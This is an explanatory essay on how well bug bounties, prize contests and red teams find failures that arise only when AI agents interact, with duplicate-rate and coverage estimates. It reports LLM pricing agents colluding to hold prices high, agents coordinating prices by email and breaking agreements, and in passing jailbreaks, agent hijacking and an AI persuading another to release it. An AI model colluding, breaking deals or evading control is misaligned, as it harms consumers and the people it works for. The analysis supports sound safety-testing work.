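# How well open calls find new failures among interacting AI agents

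## Open calls, red teams and failures that need more than one agent

An open call invites anyone to report failures of a system, usually for a reward. Software companies have long used one kind, the bug bounty, to find security flaws, and AI developers now run bounties too. The usual alternative is a dedicated red team, a selected group from inside or outside the developer that is paid for its time to look for failures in a given system. The question of how the two compare is familiar in software security, much newer for AI agents (programs that use AI models to act on someone's behalf), and newest for failures that arise only when several agents interact.

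Pricing gives a clear example of such a failure. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents run competing firms in a simulated market. Each agent was a large language model told in plain language to maximise its firm's long-run profit. In each of 300 rounds, both agents set a price, then saw both prices and their own firm's sales and profit. Nobody told them to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices, but those prices settled well above the competitive level. The first runs used GPT-4. In a repeat on GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79. The competitive price in that market is 1.47 and a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92, so the agents' average was about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

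Collusion between pricing agents doesn't show up when either agent is tested alone. When Fish and colleagues made a GPT-4 agent the only seller in a market, it came close to the maximum profit within 100 rounds, as its owner had asked. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion with other sellers, it said no. The problem appears only when the agent has a rival and holds back from undercutting it. Something similar seems to happen outside the laboratory. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), in its review of earlier research, reports that in German local markets with two petrol stations, margins rose when both used pricing software but not when only one did. Newer models that can talk to each other may collude more openly. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), three models running rival vending machines in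 a simulation began coordinating prices by email, though one of them soon sold below the minimum it had proposed.

A multi-agent failure is a harmful outcome that depends on two or more AI agents interacting and does not appear in tests of each agent alone.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts these failures by whether anyone wanted the agents to cooperate and whether they shared a goal.

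Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals. Hammond and colleagues trained one driving model on the US convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of pulling left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

Conflict is a failure to cooperate that arises because agents have different goals. For example, agents fishing a shared lake may each take too much, causing the stock to collapse. In a benchmark of this scenario and two similar ones, even the best models depleted the resource in nearly half of cases.

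Agents collude when they cooperate in ways that others have reason not to want. The usual example is German petrol stations, whose margins rose 28% in duopoly markets.

The report adds seven risk factors that can bring such failures about:

- information asymmetries, where agents hold private information
- network effects, where a small change in who connects to whom alters the whole group
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours bad behaviour
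- destabilising dynamics, where agents adapting to one another set off feedback loops
- commitment and trust, where agents cannot make believable promises, or use commitments to threaten
- emergent agency, where a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has
- multi-agent security, meaning attacks and weaknesses peculiar to groups of agents

Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. Under this rule, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training) is a single-agent failure even if the targeted model is one of fifty agents. A jailbreak that each agent passes on to the next is a multi-agent failure, because it can't spread without other agents.

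The definitions also make reports harder to judge. Two agents that agree on a price are colluding if they work for rival firms but not if they work for the same one, so judges need a statement of the agents' purpose as well as a log of their behaviour. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating, while conflict and collusion may get worse as models become more capable. If they are right, the failures most worth finding are those in which every agent does its own task well, and tests of single agents will tend to miss them.

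A group of agents can also fail when one organisation controls all of them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, considered only such groups and listed six ways that individually safe agents can fail together, including errors that cascade from agent to agent and false consensus among agents that reinforce each other's mistakes. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by studying groups of agents pursuing a business goal. It is less clear how much of this exists in deployed systems. In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced Hammond and colleagues' work, conceded that most of the dynamics had not yet emerged. At that time, anyone looking for such failures usually had to build the group of agents first.

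### Bounties, contests and red teams

A bug bounty is a standing programme. *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (2017) sets out the usual terms: an organisation authorises outsiders to test its systems and pays only for the first report of each valid flaw, where "valid" means reproducible and fixable.

The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March applies these terms to AI products. Researchers apply to take part. The scope includes text from an attacker that hijacks a user's agent at least half the time, and agents that take disallowed actions at scale on OpenAI's own website. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI runs separate private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, an aggregator's summary, gives the top reward as $7,500, for severe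 and consistently reproducible problems submitted with recommended steps. OpenAI's list doesn't mention agents interacting with each other. A report of two colluding pricing agents would probably have to be submitted under a catch-all category for other harmful actions by an agent, which requires plausible and material harm.

Palisade Research's Misalignment Bounty was a prize contest despite its name, because it had a closing date and judges chose among the entries. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that contributors submitted a prompt, a description and a packaged computing environment between 5 August and 9 September 2025. The organisers then ran an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model in each environment, used a language model to screen the logs, and picked the winners by hand. The eight judging criteria included novelty and "viral potential". Nine of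 the 295 submissions won prizes of $250 to $1,000 each, for a total of $3,750, and the other contributors were not paid.

A developer that uses a dedicated red team chooses its members before anyone has found anything. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain that OpenAI picks outside experts to suit its open questions about a model. These covered natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. The experts can get access before release, sometimes to versions without safety measures. Their instructions may be open-ended, if the aim is to discover new risks, or may specify the areas to test. They write up what they find, usually in a set format. Ahmad and colleagues admit that this takes a great deal of time and money, and that organisations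 with fewer resources may not manage it at scale.

People in the field do not separate these terms very strictly. Ahmad and colleagues count public bounty challenges as one setting for red teaming. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) urged developers to pilot bounties for bias and safety problems. It distinguished red teams, which used internal resources, from bounties, which gave outsiders a formal way to raise concerns.

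For multi-agent failures, how searchers are paid may matter more than whether they are insiders or outsiders. Unlike a bounty hunter, a red team member is paid even when a search finds nothing. Fish and colleagues' main experiment needed 42 runs of 300 rounds with two agents, or about 25,000 calls to a language model, to establish with confidence what the agents did. A bounty hunter would bear the cost of such an experiment alone and recover it only if the report was valid, in scope and first. A red team with early access can also run several copies of an unreleased agent against each other, which no outsider can do.

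### What counts as new

A finding can be new at three levels. An instance is one observed failure, a variant is the same failure with details changed, and a class is a kind of failure with its own cause.

If someone had sent the GPT-4 pricing result to an open call in January 2024, it would have been a new instance, since nobody had seen those particular agents collude on price. It would also have been a new variant, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Fish and colleagues claim the first experimental study of such collusion by agents built on language models. But the class of failure was already known. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had shown that pricing programs using Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method, reach high prices in the same market model. The cause looks much the same too. In both studies, the agents behaved as if they were following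 a scheme of reward and punishment, in which one agent responds to the other's price cut by lowering its own prices for several rounds.

Once a class of failure is known, variants of it are easy to produce. Fish and colleagues got a different price level by changing a few lines of the agents' instructions, and they also got low bids from two agents in an auction. A call that paid for each such variant could spend its whole budget on one discovery.

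Some cases are hard to classify. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the agents sell several goods and divide up the markets, whereas Fish and colleagues' agents keep one price high. If fear of retaliation keeps each agent out of the other's markets, this is a variant of price collusion. If the agents drift into specialising, the cause is different and the remedy presumably is too, so it would be a separate class. Even then, the class would not have been new in 2024, because Fish and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Q-learning agents divided a market in auctions.

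MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance*, part of a public catalogue of software weaknesses, provides a hierarchy for such decisions. Its levels, from most general to most specific, are pillars, classes, bases and variants. MITRE defines a base weakness as one with enough detail for a reader to infer how to detect and prevent it, so "class" as used for agents here corresponds more closely to MITRE's base. Miscoordination, conflict and collusion are much broader, close to MITRE's pillars, and a judge who treated those three as the classes would hardly ever count a failure as new.

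### From submissions to yield

The effectiveness of a search comes down to a chain:

*yield = submissions × share valid × share new as a class × share truly multi-agent*

Each share applies to what remains after the previous step, and several reports of the same new class count as one. The yield then has to be compared with the cost of rewards or wages, computing, and triage (sorting valid reports from invalid ones, new from known, and serious from minor).

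Suppose an open call receives 300 submissions, of which a third are valid. If one in twenty of the valid ones shows a new class of failure, and one in five of those needs more than one agent, the call finds one new multi-agent failure. For a red team assigned to test only groups of agents, nearly all findings would involve more than one agent, so with the other shares unchanged it would get the same result from 60 findings. A large number of submissions is therefore not enough to make an open call worthwhile unless the crowd also finds kinds of failure that a red team would miss.

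More submissions may even lower the shares. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), which examines why reviewers reject bounty reports, refers to the open-source project curl, whose founder has described the burden of AI-generated bug reports. Such reports take little effort to write, but someone still has to read them.

The last share is easy to overestimate. In one winning entry in Palisade's contest, a second AI persuades the first to release it during a standoff. Turtayev and colleagues point out that the second AI's actions are scripted, so the entry tests only one agent.

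Yield also differs from coverage, which is the share of existing failure classes that a search has found. Five new classes would be most of the total if six exist, but only 1% if five hundred do. Nobody knows the total for groups of AI agents.

### Why the evidence comes from software

Bug bounties have produced a far larger record than any comparable effort for AI agents. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) reports that the bounty platform HackerOne alone had over 1,400 participating organisations, 450,000 registered hackers and more than $62 million in rewards. Many bug reports are public, and researchers have studied single programmes in detail, as *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) did for the browsers Chromium and Firefox.

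Large AI contests exist too, but they mostly measure how often people reach a known target. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a dataset of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 participants on 30 challenges. Whoever sets a challenge has already decided which failure to look for, so the count doesn't measure how often participants found a kind of failure that nobody had thought of.

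The software record is only an analogy. A software flaw normally sits in one product, with one owner who can reproduce it and ship a fix. The pricing failure arises between two agents that may belong to different firms, its size varies from run to run, and there is no faulty line of code to repair. Findings about how people respond to rewards, or how often they repeat one another's work, should still apply reasonably well, because the people and the terms of payment are similar. The share of reports that are valid is a much weaker guide, because it depends on what it takes to reproduce and fix a flaw.

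## How often a crowd reports the same thing, and what repeats reveal

Web browsers provide some of the best data on how often people report the same security flaw, because their developers keep detailed public records of reports. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* uses these records for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, from September 2008 to September 2022, and for Firefox from January 2012 to September 2022. Of 25,358 valid reports on Chromium, 3,905 (15.4%) were duplicates, meaning they described a flaw already on record. For Firefox, 1,262 of 6,066 valid reports (20.8%) were duplicates.

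To clean the records, the researchers traced each chain of duplicates back to the original report. They kept only the earliest report from each person about each flaw, so that nobody could duplicate their own work. Their analysis of rediscovery (a second person finding the same flaw independently) also excluded cases where Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had replaced an incomplete report with a new one. Among the remaining reports, internal staff and tools supplied 52% of those for Chromium and 70% of those for Firefox, so the duplicate rates describe everyone who was searching, not just outsiders.

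The share of flaws that people rediscover is lower than the duplicate rate, partly because one flaw can have several duplicate reports. This share also differs between stable releases, which ordinary users run, and development releases, which mostly testers and bug hunters use.

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found again at least once | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
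| External reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days to a patch | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

In Chromium, people rediscovered flaws in stable releases twice as often as flaws in development releases. But more than six times as many outsiders were reporting flaws in the stable releases, and those flaws stayed unpatched for more than six times as long. Because so much more searching only doubled the rediscovery rate, the stable flaws were probably harder to find. The researchers concluded that developers had already caught many of the easy ones. A rediscovery rate therefore depends on how many people search and for how long, as well as on how hard the flaws are to find. Firefox had 29 duplicates per 100 original reports in 2012 but 10 in 2021, when it received fewer than half as many valid reports.

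Most rediscoveries came soon after the first report. For each day, the researchers divided the number of unpatched flaws that someone rediscovered by the number still unpatched. This probability fell quickly over the first few days and then levelled off into a long tail. They wondered whether hunters were saving up flaws in development releases to earn more for them once the release was stable, but found no sign that either developer paid more for flaws in stable releases. They concluded that a limited pool of flaws is quick to find, while others can stay hidden for a long time.

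An open call about AI agents would probably begin similarly, with many people reporting price collusion because they had read about it. Organizers could learn little about hard-to-find failures from a high duplicate rate in the first week.

### Why bounty platforms report higher rates

Bounty platforms usually report higher duplicate rates. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* cites a rate of 30–40% and attributes this to competition, since several people may spend weeks working towards the same reward. Bugcrowd's *The State of Bug Bounty* (2015), which covers the platform's programmes from 2013 to mid-2015, gives rates of 39.5% for public programmes and 32.1% for invitation-only ones.

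These percentages are shares of all submissions, including invalid ones, whereas the browser figures are shares of valid reports. According to eWEEK's *Average Bug Bounty Payout Now Over $500, Bugcrowd Finds*, Bugcrowd had received 54,114 submissions by March 2016, of which 19,574 were duplicates and 9,963 were valid and new. Duplicates were 36% of all submissions but 66% of those that described a real flaw. The gap between browsers and platforms is therefore wider when both use the same denominator.

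A duplicate rate based on all submissions can also change even if people search the same way. According to Laszka (2016), HackerOne reduced its share of invalid reports from 54% to about 25% by limiting who could report and how often. Suppose 100 submissions include 54 invalid reports, 26 new flaws and 20 duplicates. If only the number of invalid reports changes, and they fall to a quarter of the total, the duplicate rate rises from 20% to 33%, although the same people have found the same flaws.

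The remaining gap between browsers and platforms has several possible causes. Bugcrowd's clients mostly wanted tests of websites and mobile apps, and the most common finding was cross-site scripting, a web flaw that many hunters know how to look for. Platforms may also count a report as a duplicate if the organisation's own staff already knew about the flaw. The published figures don't separate these causes.

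Opening a programme to everyone seems to add duplicates. Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer (2025), in *Platform Openness*, analysed more than 480,000 Bugcrowd submissions from 2012 to mid-2021 and found that the odds of a submission being a duplicate were 25% lower in private programmes than in public ones. They also found that 86 programmes that switched from private to public gained about 23 submissions a week compared with programmes that stayed private. These included six new flaws and seven duplicates, and most of the other ten were presumably invalid. The organisations therefore had nearly four extra reports to read for each extra flaw, and the increase faded after three or four weeks.

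A red team can avoid much of this repetition by agreeing on who looks where. *Observations From an Online Security Competition* drew on focus groups with the five best teams in a 2019 hacking contest and found that they divided the work by speciality, which reduced duplicate work. Bounty hunters who compete for the same reward have little reason to divide the work.

### What counts as the same failure

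A duplicate rate also depends on how finely the judges distinguish findings. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* recommends paying for any in-scope finding that leads the client to change something. Two similar flaws that need separate fixes therefore count as two finds, even if they have the same kind of cause. This makes sense for a company that has to repair both, but it is a much finer standard than requiring each find to be a new class of failure.

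For any set of valid reports,

*duplicate rate = 1 − (distinct findings ÷ reports)*

Suppose a call about AI agents receives 60 valid reports, which describe 45 variants belonging to 20 classes. If the judges count variants, 15 of the 60 reports are repeats (25%). If they count classes, 40 are repeats (67%). If they use only the three broad headings of miscoordination, conflict and collusion, at least 57 are repeats (95%).

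Grouping findings into broader categories can never lower the repeat rate. The Chromium figure of 15.4% treats each flaw as distinct. Even if those 25,358 reports covered a thousand types of weakness, 96% of them would repeat a type already reported. Organizers of a call for new classes of multi-agent failure should therefore expect far more repetition than in the software figures, even if participants duplicate one another's work no more often than bug hunters do.

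### Estimating what nobody has found

Duplicates take time to read, and the race to be first can make reports worse. O'Hare and Shepherd (2020), in *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification*, describe bug hunters who rush to submit reports that lack essential details. While the organisation is asking for those details, someone else may send a fuller report of the same flaw, but the fuller report still counts as a duplicate. Ordinary bug tracking, by contrast, encourages people to reproduce one another's reports.

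A second report of the same failure is more useful for AI agents than for ordinary software, because agents behave differently from run to run. If two people independently observe the same agents keeping prices high, the result is less likely to be a fluke.

Repeats also help estimate how much remains undiscovered. Ecologists face this problem when they sample rainforest insects and want to know how many species they missed. If most species in the sample appear only once, there are probably many more to find. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the ecologists' methods to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The same formulas work for reports, with classes of failure in place of species.

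The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next report will show a new class:

*chance of a new class ≈ f₁ ÷ n*

Here *n* is the number of valid reports and *f₁* is the number of classes with exactly one report. This works because, if we remove one report at random, its class is missing from the rest only when it was the only report in that class, which is true of *f₁* of the *n* reports.

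In the example of 60 reports in 20 classes, suppose that 10 classes have one report each, 4 have two, and the other 6 account for the remaining 42 reports. The chance that the next report shows a new class is about 10 ÷ 60, or 17%, so the organisers should expect to read about six more valid reports to find one. If only one new class in five needs more than one agent, they should expect to read about thirty to find a new class that does. That class might still be known outside the call.

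A second formula, called Chao1, estimates how many classes nobody has reported:

*unseen classes ≈ f₁² ÷ 2f₂*

Here *f₂* is the number of classes with exactly two reports. In the example, the estimate is 10² ÷ 8, or 12.5 unseen classes, so the call would have found 20 of about 32 classes, a coverage of roughly 62%. Böhme's version also multiplies by (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*, which lowers the estimate to 12.3.

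The formula is easiest to derive if all classes are equally easy to find. Suppose each is reported λ times on average, and the reports arrive independently. The numbers of classes with zero, one and two reports will then be roughly in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first, the number of classes nobody has reported. If some classes are harder to find than others, the true number will tend to be higher, so 12.5 is better treated as a minimum.

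Böhme tried these estimates on a fuzzer that tested an image-processing library for a week. The "species" were the different paths that inputs took through the program. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, including 447 reached only once and 70 reached twice, which gave a Chao1 estimate of about 6,370 paths in total. After 24 hours, the estimate was only about 5,200. This was too low, since the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. The 12-hour estimate was about 18% higher than the final estimate of 5,408.

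Part of the problem is that this fuzzer builds on inputs that have already produced something new, so it does not sample at random. People do something similar when they read about a failure and try variations on it. The fuzzer had also run more than 60 million inputs before the first of these estimates, so an estimate from 60 reports would be much rougher.

Even so, the formulas were more useful than the time since the last discovery. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had found no new path for nearly 18 minutes, although the Good–Turing estimate implied a new one about every minute and a half. At 24 hours, it had found a new path just 31 seconds earlier, but the expected wait had grown to about 15 minutes. Organisers who close a call because nothing new came in last week could be misled in the same way.

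If an organisation runs both an open call and a red team, it can make another estimate from the overlap between their findings:

*total classes ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m*

Suppose the red team finds 12 classes of failure and the crowd finds 15, including 6 that the red team also found. The crowd has then found half of the red team's classes. If it has also found half of all classes, there are 30 in total. Together, the two groups have found 21, which leaves about 9 unseen. The red team's coverage is 40% and the crowd's is 50%. This comparison requires the groups to work separately and use the same definition of a class.

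### When the estimates mislead

Paying only for the first report discourages repeats, because a hunter who finds something obvious may assume that others have already reported it and not bother to write it up. Missing repeats make a search look less complete than it is. In the example with 60 reports, suppose that two of the four classes reported twice had been reported only once because their second finders kept quiet. There would be 58 reports, with 12 classes reported once and 2 reported twice. The estimated chance of a new class would rise from 17% to 21%, and the estimated number of unseen classes from 12.5 to 36. An organiser who wants to use these formulas should keep submissions hidden from other entrants until the call closes, and perhaps pay a little for independent repeats.

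In software, patches remove repeats too, because nobody can find a flaw in the current version once developers have fixed it. If the pool of flaws never changed, duplicates should become more common as a programme gets older. Zrahia and colleagues found that they became slightly less common on Bugcrowd, which they attributed to fewer submissions and a lower chance of finding anything valid. Patching may also have contributed. A call about AI agents could avoid this effect by leaving the agents unchanged throughout.

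Shared tools, by contrast, produce many repeats even when much remains to be found. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is a recent example. In April, Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, a kernel maintainer, as saying that security reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. He said most were now correct, but maintainers were seeing duplicates every day, which had never happened before. In Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" by people using the same tools. The kernel's guidance for reporters, *Security bugs*, now tells them to treat any bug found with AI as public, because several people tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day".

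If fifty entrants ask the same AI model where to look for failures, they may largely repeat the same search. The Good–Turing estimate could still be accurate for the next report from those entrants, but it would be a poor guide to what people with other tools or ideas might find, and Chao1 would underestimate the number of unseen classes. One check is to ask entrants which tools they used and calculate the estimates separately for each group.

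The overlap estimate has a similar weakness, because a crowd and a red team may both find the easy failures and miss the hard ones. Suppose there are 60 classes of failure, 10 easy and 50 hard. The red team finds 7 easy classes and 5 hard ones, while the crowd finds 8 easy and 7 hard. If they search independently among the easy classes and among the hard ones, they should have about six classes in common. These are the same counts as before (12 for the red team, 15 for the crowd and 6 shared), so the formula would again give a total of 30, half the true number.

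The estimated total will instead be too high if the two groups specialise in different things, because they will share few finds. In the browser records, staff and outsiders reported significantly different types of flaw, which suggests that this does happen.

Small judging decisions can matter just as much. In the 60-report example, suppose a judge merges two of the classes that have one report each. That leaves 19 classes, of which 8 have one report and 5 have two, and roughly halves the Chao1 estimate of unseen classes, from 12.5 to 6.4. Such decisions are likely to be harder for AI agent failures than for software bugs, where a fix can show whether two reports have the same cause. Organisers should therefore have two judges sort the reports independently and publish both estimates.

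No formula can correct for a test environment that rules out a failure. Böhme notes that his statistical claims apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. For instance, more runs of the pricing experiments could never have produced the email coordination seen in the vending machine simulation, because the pricing agents had no email. If a call used that pricing market and continued until every class had at least two reports, the Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates would both be zero, even though adding email might produce a new class on the first day.

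## Who makes the finds, and what higher rewards change

In most bug bounties, a few hunters make a large share of the finds. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) describes an extreme case, Open Bug Bounty, a platform for reporting flaws in websites. Between 2015 and late 2017, just over 700 hunters disclosed nearly 160,000 cross-site scripting flaws there, an average of more than 200 each. The median hunter disclosed ten, while the most productive disclosed over 23,000. The paper concludes that simply adding hunters would be unlikely to raise the total much, but losing some of the best would probably cut it substantially.

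None of these disclosures revealed a new class of flaw, because cross-site scripting was already well known. An open call for new kinds of failure gains nothing from more reports of known kinds, so a larger crowd helps only if it finds different kinds of failure.

### What a larger crowd adds

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied the rewards that 35 public programmes on HackerOne had paid by February 2016. The number of rewarded bugs rose slightly faster than the number of researchers taking part:

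*bugs found ∝ researchers¹·¹⁰*

A programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many bugs, or 7% more per researcher. The exponent behind this estimate is uncertain by about 0.03. It would be well below 1 if the extra researchers had mostly repeated other people's finds, because programmes normally reward only the first report of a bug.

However, this compares different programmes and doesn't show what happens when one programme grows. A company with hundreds of websites attracts more hunters than a company with one, and it also has more bugs to find. The data consist of rewards, so the count of researchers probably leaves out everyone who tried and earned nothing. The formula may describe successful hunters well but be little help in predicting what another hundred ordinary entrants would add.

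Individual results in these programmes were also uneven, though less so than on Open Bug Bounty. At the upper end, the share of researchers with more than *x* finds in a programme fell roughly as *x*⁻¹·⁶³, so researchers above a threshold ten times higher were about 43 times rarer. If the whole distribution followed this curve, the top tenth of researchers would account for about 41% of the finds. An exponent of 1.63 gives a finite theoretical average number of finds per researcher, and Maillart and colleagues concluded that a programme's total depends mainly on how many researchers take part. With an exponent of 1 or less, the average would be infinite, and one exceptional person could make more finds than everyone else combined.

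They explain this with an argument from Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*. Suppose a particular bug makes a fraction *E* of a tester's tests fail. The chance that it survives *t* random tests is e^(−*Et*), so common bugs disappear quickly and rare ones linger. In a large program, the number of bugs with a failure rate near *E* is roughly proportional to 1/*E*. Each of them adds *E* × e^(−*Et*) to the program's overall failure rate, so the *E* cancels, and adding up over all values of *E* gives

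*failure rate ≈ k ÷ t*

where *k* is a constant. Halving the failure rate therefore takes as many further tests as the tester has already run.

Testers also concentrate on what they know and on how they expect people to use the program. For a bug outside that area, *E* is zero, so the same tester could continue forever without finding it. A tester with different habits may find it almost at once. Brady and colleagues say this matches their experience that a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, and the next tester then finds important bugs quite quickly. They recommend having testers work in parallel so that each finds bugs more often.

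The HackerOne results support this argument. As a researcher found more bugs in one programme, the chance of finding another fell faster than the total reward rose, so the expected payoff from continuing fell. Across all programmes together, it rose slightly. Maillart and colleagues take this as evidence that each researcher has a particular set of skills and soon runs out of bugs those skills can find in a single programme. But researchers may also stop because rivals have found the remaining bugs, or because they have had a better offer. In the same data, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 to 1.4 fewer reports to each existing one.

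The argument should also apply to AI agents, because the interactions people think to test depend on their background. An economist would probably put agents in a market, while a traffic engineer might put them at a junction. Maillart and colleagues advise programmes to recruit new researchers instead of concentrating on those who have already done well. They criticise Uber's plan to hire from among its bounty hunters, partly because it could discourage anyone who didn't expect a job offer.

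Newcomers are also useful because finds slow down. Across the 35 programmes, the rate of discovery fell roughly in proportion to *t*⁻⁰·⁴⁰, where *t* is the time since the programme began. At that rate, the tenth week would bring about 40% as many finds as the first, and half of a year's finds would arrive in the first 16 weeks. This is an average, though. Twitter's rate stayed almost constant, and the rate at VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

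A call about AI agents could therefore run in short rounds, with new agents or environments introduced between rounds to bring people back. Maillart and colleagues similarly suggest publicising major software updates and perhaps raising rewards temporarily. But each change of agents makes earlier estimates of undiscovered failures out of date.

### A crowd against a team of specialists

Suppose each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of finding a particular class of failure, and one person's success doesn't affect anyone else's. Each misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore

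*chance that someone finds it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If 500 entrants each have a 0.2% chance of finding the class, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will find it. For a red team of five specialists with a 10% chance each, the figure is 41%. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI agents. The crowd does better here because it is a hundred times as large as the red team, while each specialist is only fifty times as likely to succeed as an entrant.

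Most of the crowd may have no chance of finding a multi-agent failure. To look for price collusion, for example, an entrant first has to build a simulated market. If only 1% of entrants can build the environment that a failure needs, just five people can search for it. If each has a 0.2% chance of finding it, their combined chance is about 1%. The crowd would need about 263 capable entrants to match the red team.

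The problem here is the loss of searchers; uneven ability alone would not be a problem. If the five capable entrants had a 20% chance each, the crowd's chance would be 67%, slightly higher than with 500 equal entrants. So an organiser needs to know both how many entrants are capable and how good they are. If they are no better than the rest, the organiser could restore the 63% chance by giving everyone a working environment, though only for failures that can occur in that environment. AI tools that write code should increase the share of entrants who can build their own environment, so 1% may be too low.

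A large crowd is more than enough to find easy failures. If each of 500 participants has a 5% chance of finding a given failure, at least one almost certainly will, and on average 25 will. The organiser then has about 24 duplicate reports to read.

The calculation also assumes that people succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful when many of them use the same AI models and read the same papers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody can find the failure with the crowd's shared tools and ideas, and otherwise each entrant has a 0.4% chance of finding it. The average chance per entrant is still 0.2%, but the crowd's chance falls from 63% to 43%. Doubling the crowd to 1,000 raises that chance only to 49%, and no crowd with the same tools and ideas can get above 50%.

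Red teams have this problem too. If the five specialists have a 50% chance of sharing a blind spot and otherwise a 20% chance each, their combined chance falls from 41% to 34%. Teammates are probably more likely than strangers to share a blind spot, since they work together and the same person may have picked them all. But they can tell each other what they have tried. Recruiting people who use different methods would help a red team or a crowd more than adding people who work the same way.

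### Whether more rivals reduce effort

A larger crowd could also lower *p* itself, because people may not try as hard when they have little chance of winning. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested this with data from TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve algorithm problems in 75 minutes. TopCoder divided entrants into groups of up to 20, gave the groups the same problems and awarded any prizes within each group. Nearly all groups had 15 to 20 members, and much of the variation came from people who registered but didn't turn up. The researchers could therefore compare groups of different sizes on the same problem, after adjusting for skill, and had 9,661 such comparisons covering 645 problems.

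Each additional competitor lowered the group's average score by about 4.6 points, from a typical average of 283. The best score fell by only 0.9 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no change. In their explanation, everyone tries a little less hard, but the extra attempt makes an exceptional result more likely.

The balance between these effects depended on the problem. TopCoder's designers labelled each problem with the fields of knowledge it drew on, such as geometry or graph theory. Problems from a single field usually had a standard solution, and their best score fell by about 5.5 points with each extra competitor. When a problem combined fields, it was harder to predict which approach would work, and the best score rose by about 2.2 points with each extra competitor. The 2.2-point gain is the difference between two estimates with standard errors of 2.4 and 3.1 points,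 so it could easily be smaller or larger. Boudreau and colleagues recommend open entry only when a problem is highly uncertain.

In a dissertation on contest theory, Korpeoglu (2015) argues that earlier models left out a benefit of competition. With more entrants, the runner-up is likely to be stronger, so anyone who wants to win has to work harder. By this reasoning, open entry is the best choice more often than the earlier models implied.

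Searching for unknown failures among AI agents is extremely uncertain, which favours letting everyone in. An open call also gains more from additional entrants than a contest with one winner, because it benefits from every distinct class of failure found. However, the effect of going from 15 competitors to 20 is weak evidence of what happens when going from 20 to 500. TopCoder's competitors also received a precise problem and automatic scoring, whereas someone looking for multi-agent failures may spend days on an environment before learning anything. Rivals probably discourage people more when taking part takes that much time.

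### What Google got for higher rewards

*Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* cites earlier research in which programmes with higher expected rewards received more reports. But programmes that pay well may also be larger and better known, so that comparison can't show whether raising a programme's rewards would bring in more reports.

In July 2024, Google raised its main bounty's maximum reward for the most important products, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010, but kept rewards for the lowest tier the same. Before that, the bounty's rewards had hardly changed since 2013. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the bugs that people reported from January 2023 to June 2024 with those from the six months after the change. They counted only distinct vulnerabilities that Google had confirmed and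 left out bugs from special grants and events, which gave them 957 bugs from 487 researchers. For comparison, they used Google's bounties for abuse problems and open-source software, whose published rewards had not changed.

The number of bugs rose about 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3 a month, compared with 11% in the other two bounties. To check for a sudden jump in July 2024, the researchers fitted one trend line to the months before the change and another to the months after it. The gap between the lines at that point was about 10 bugs a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −8 to 28, so this is not clear evidence that higher rewards increased the total.

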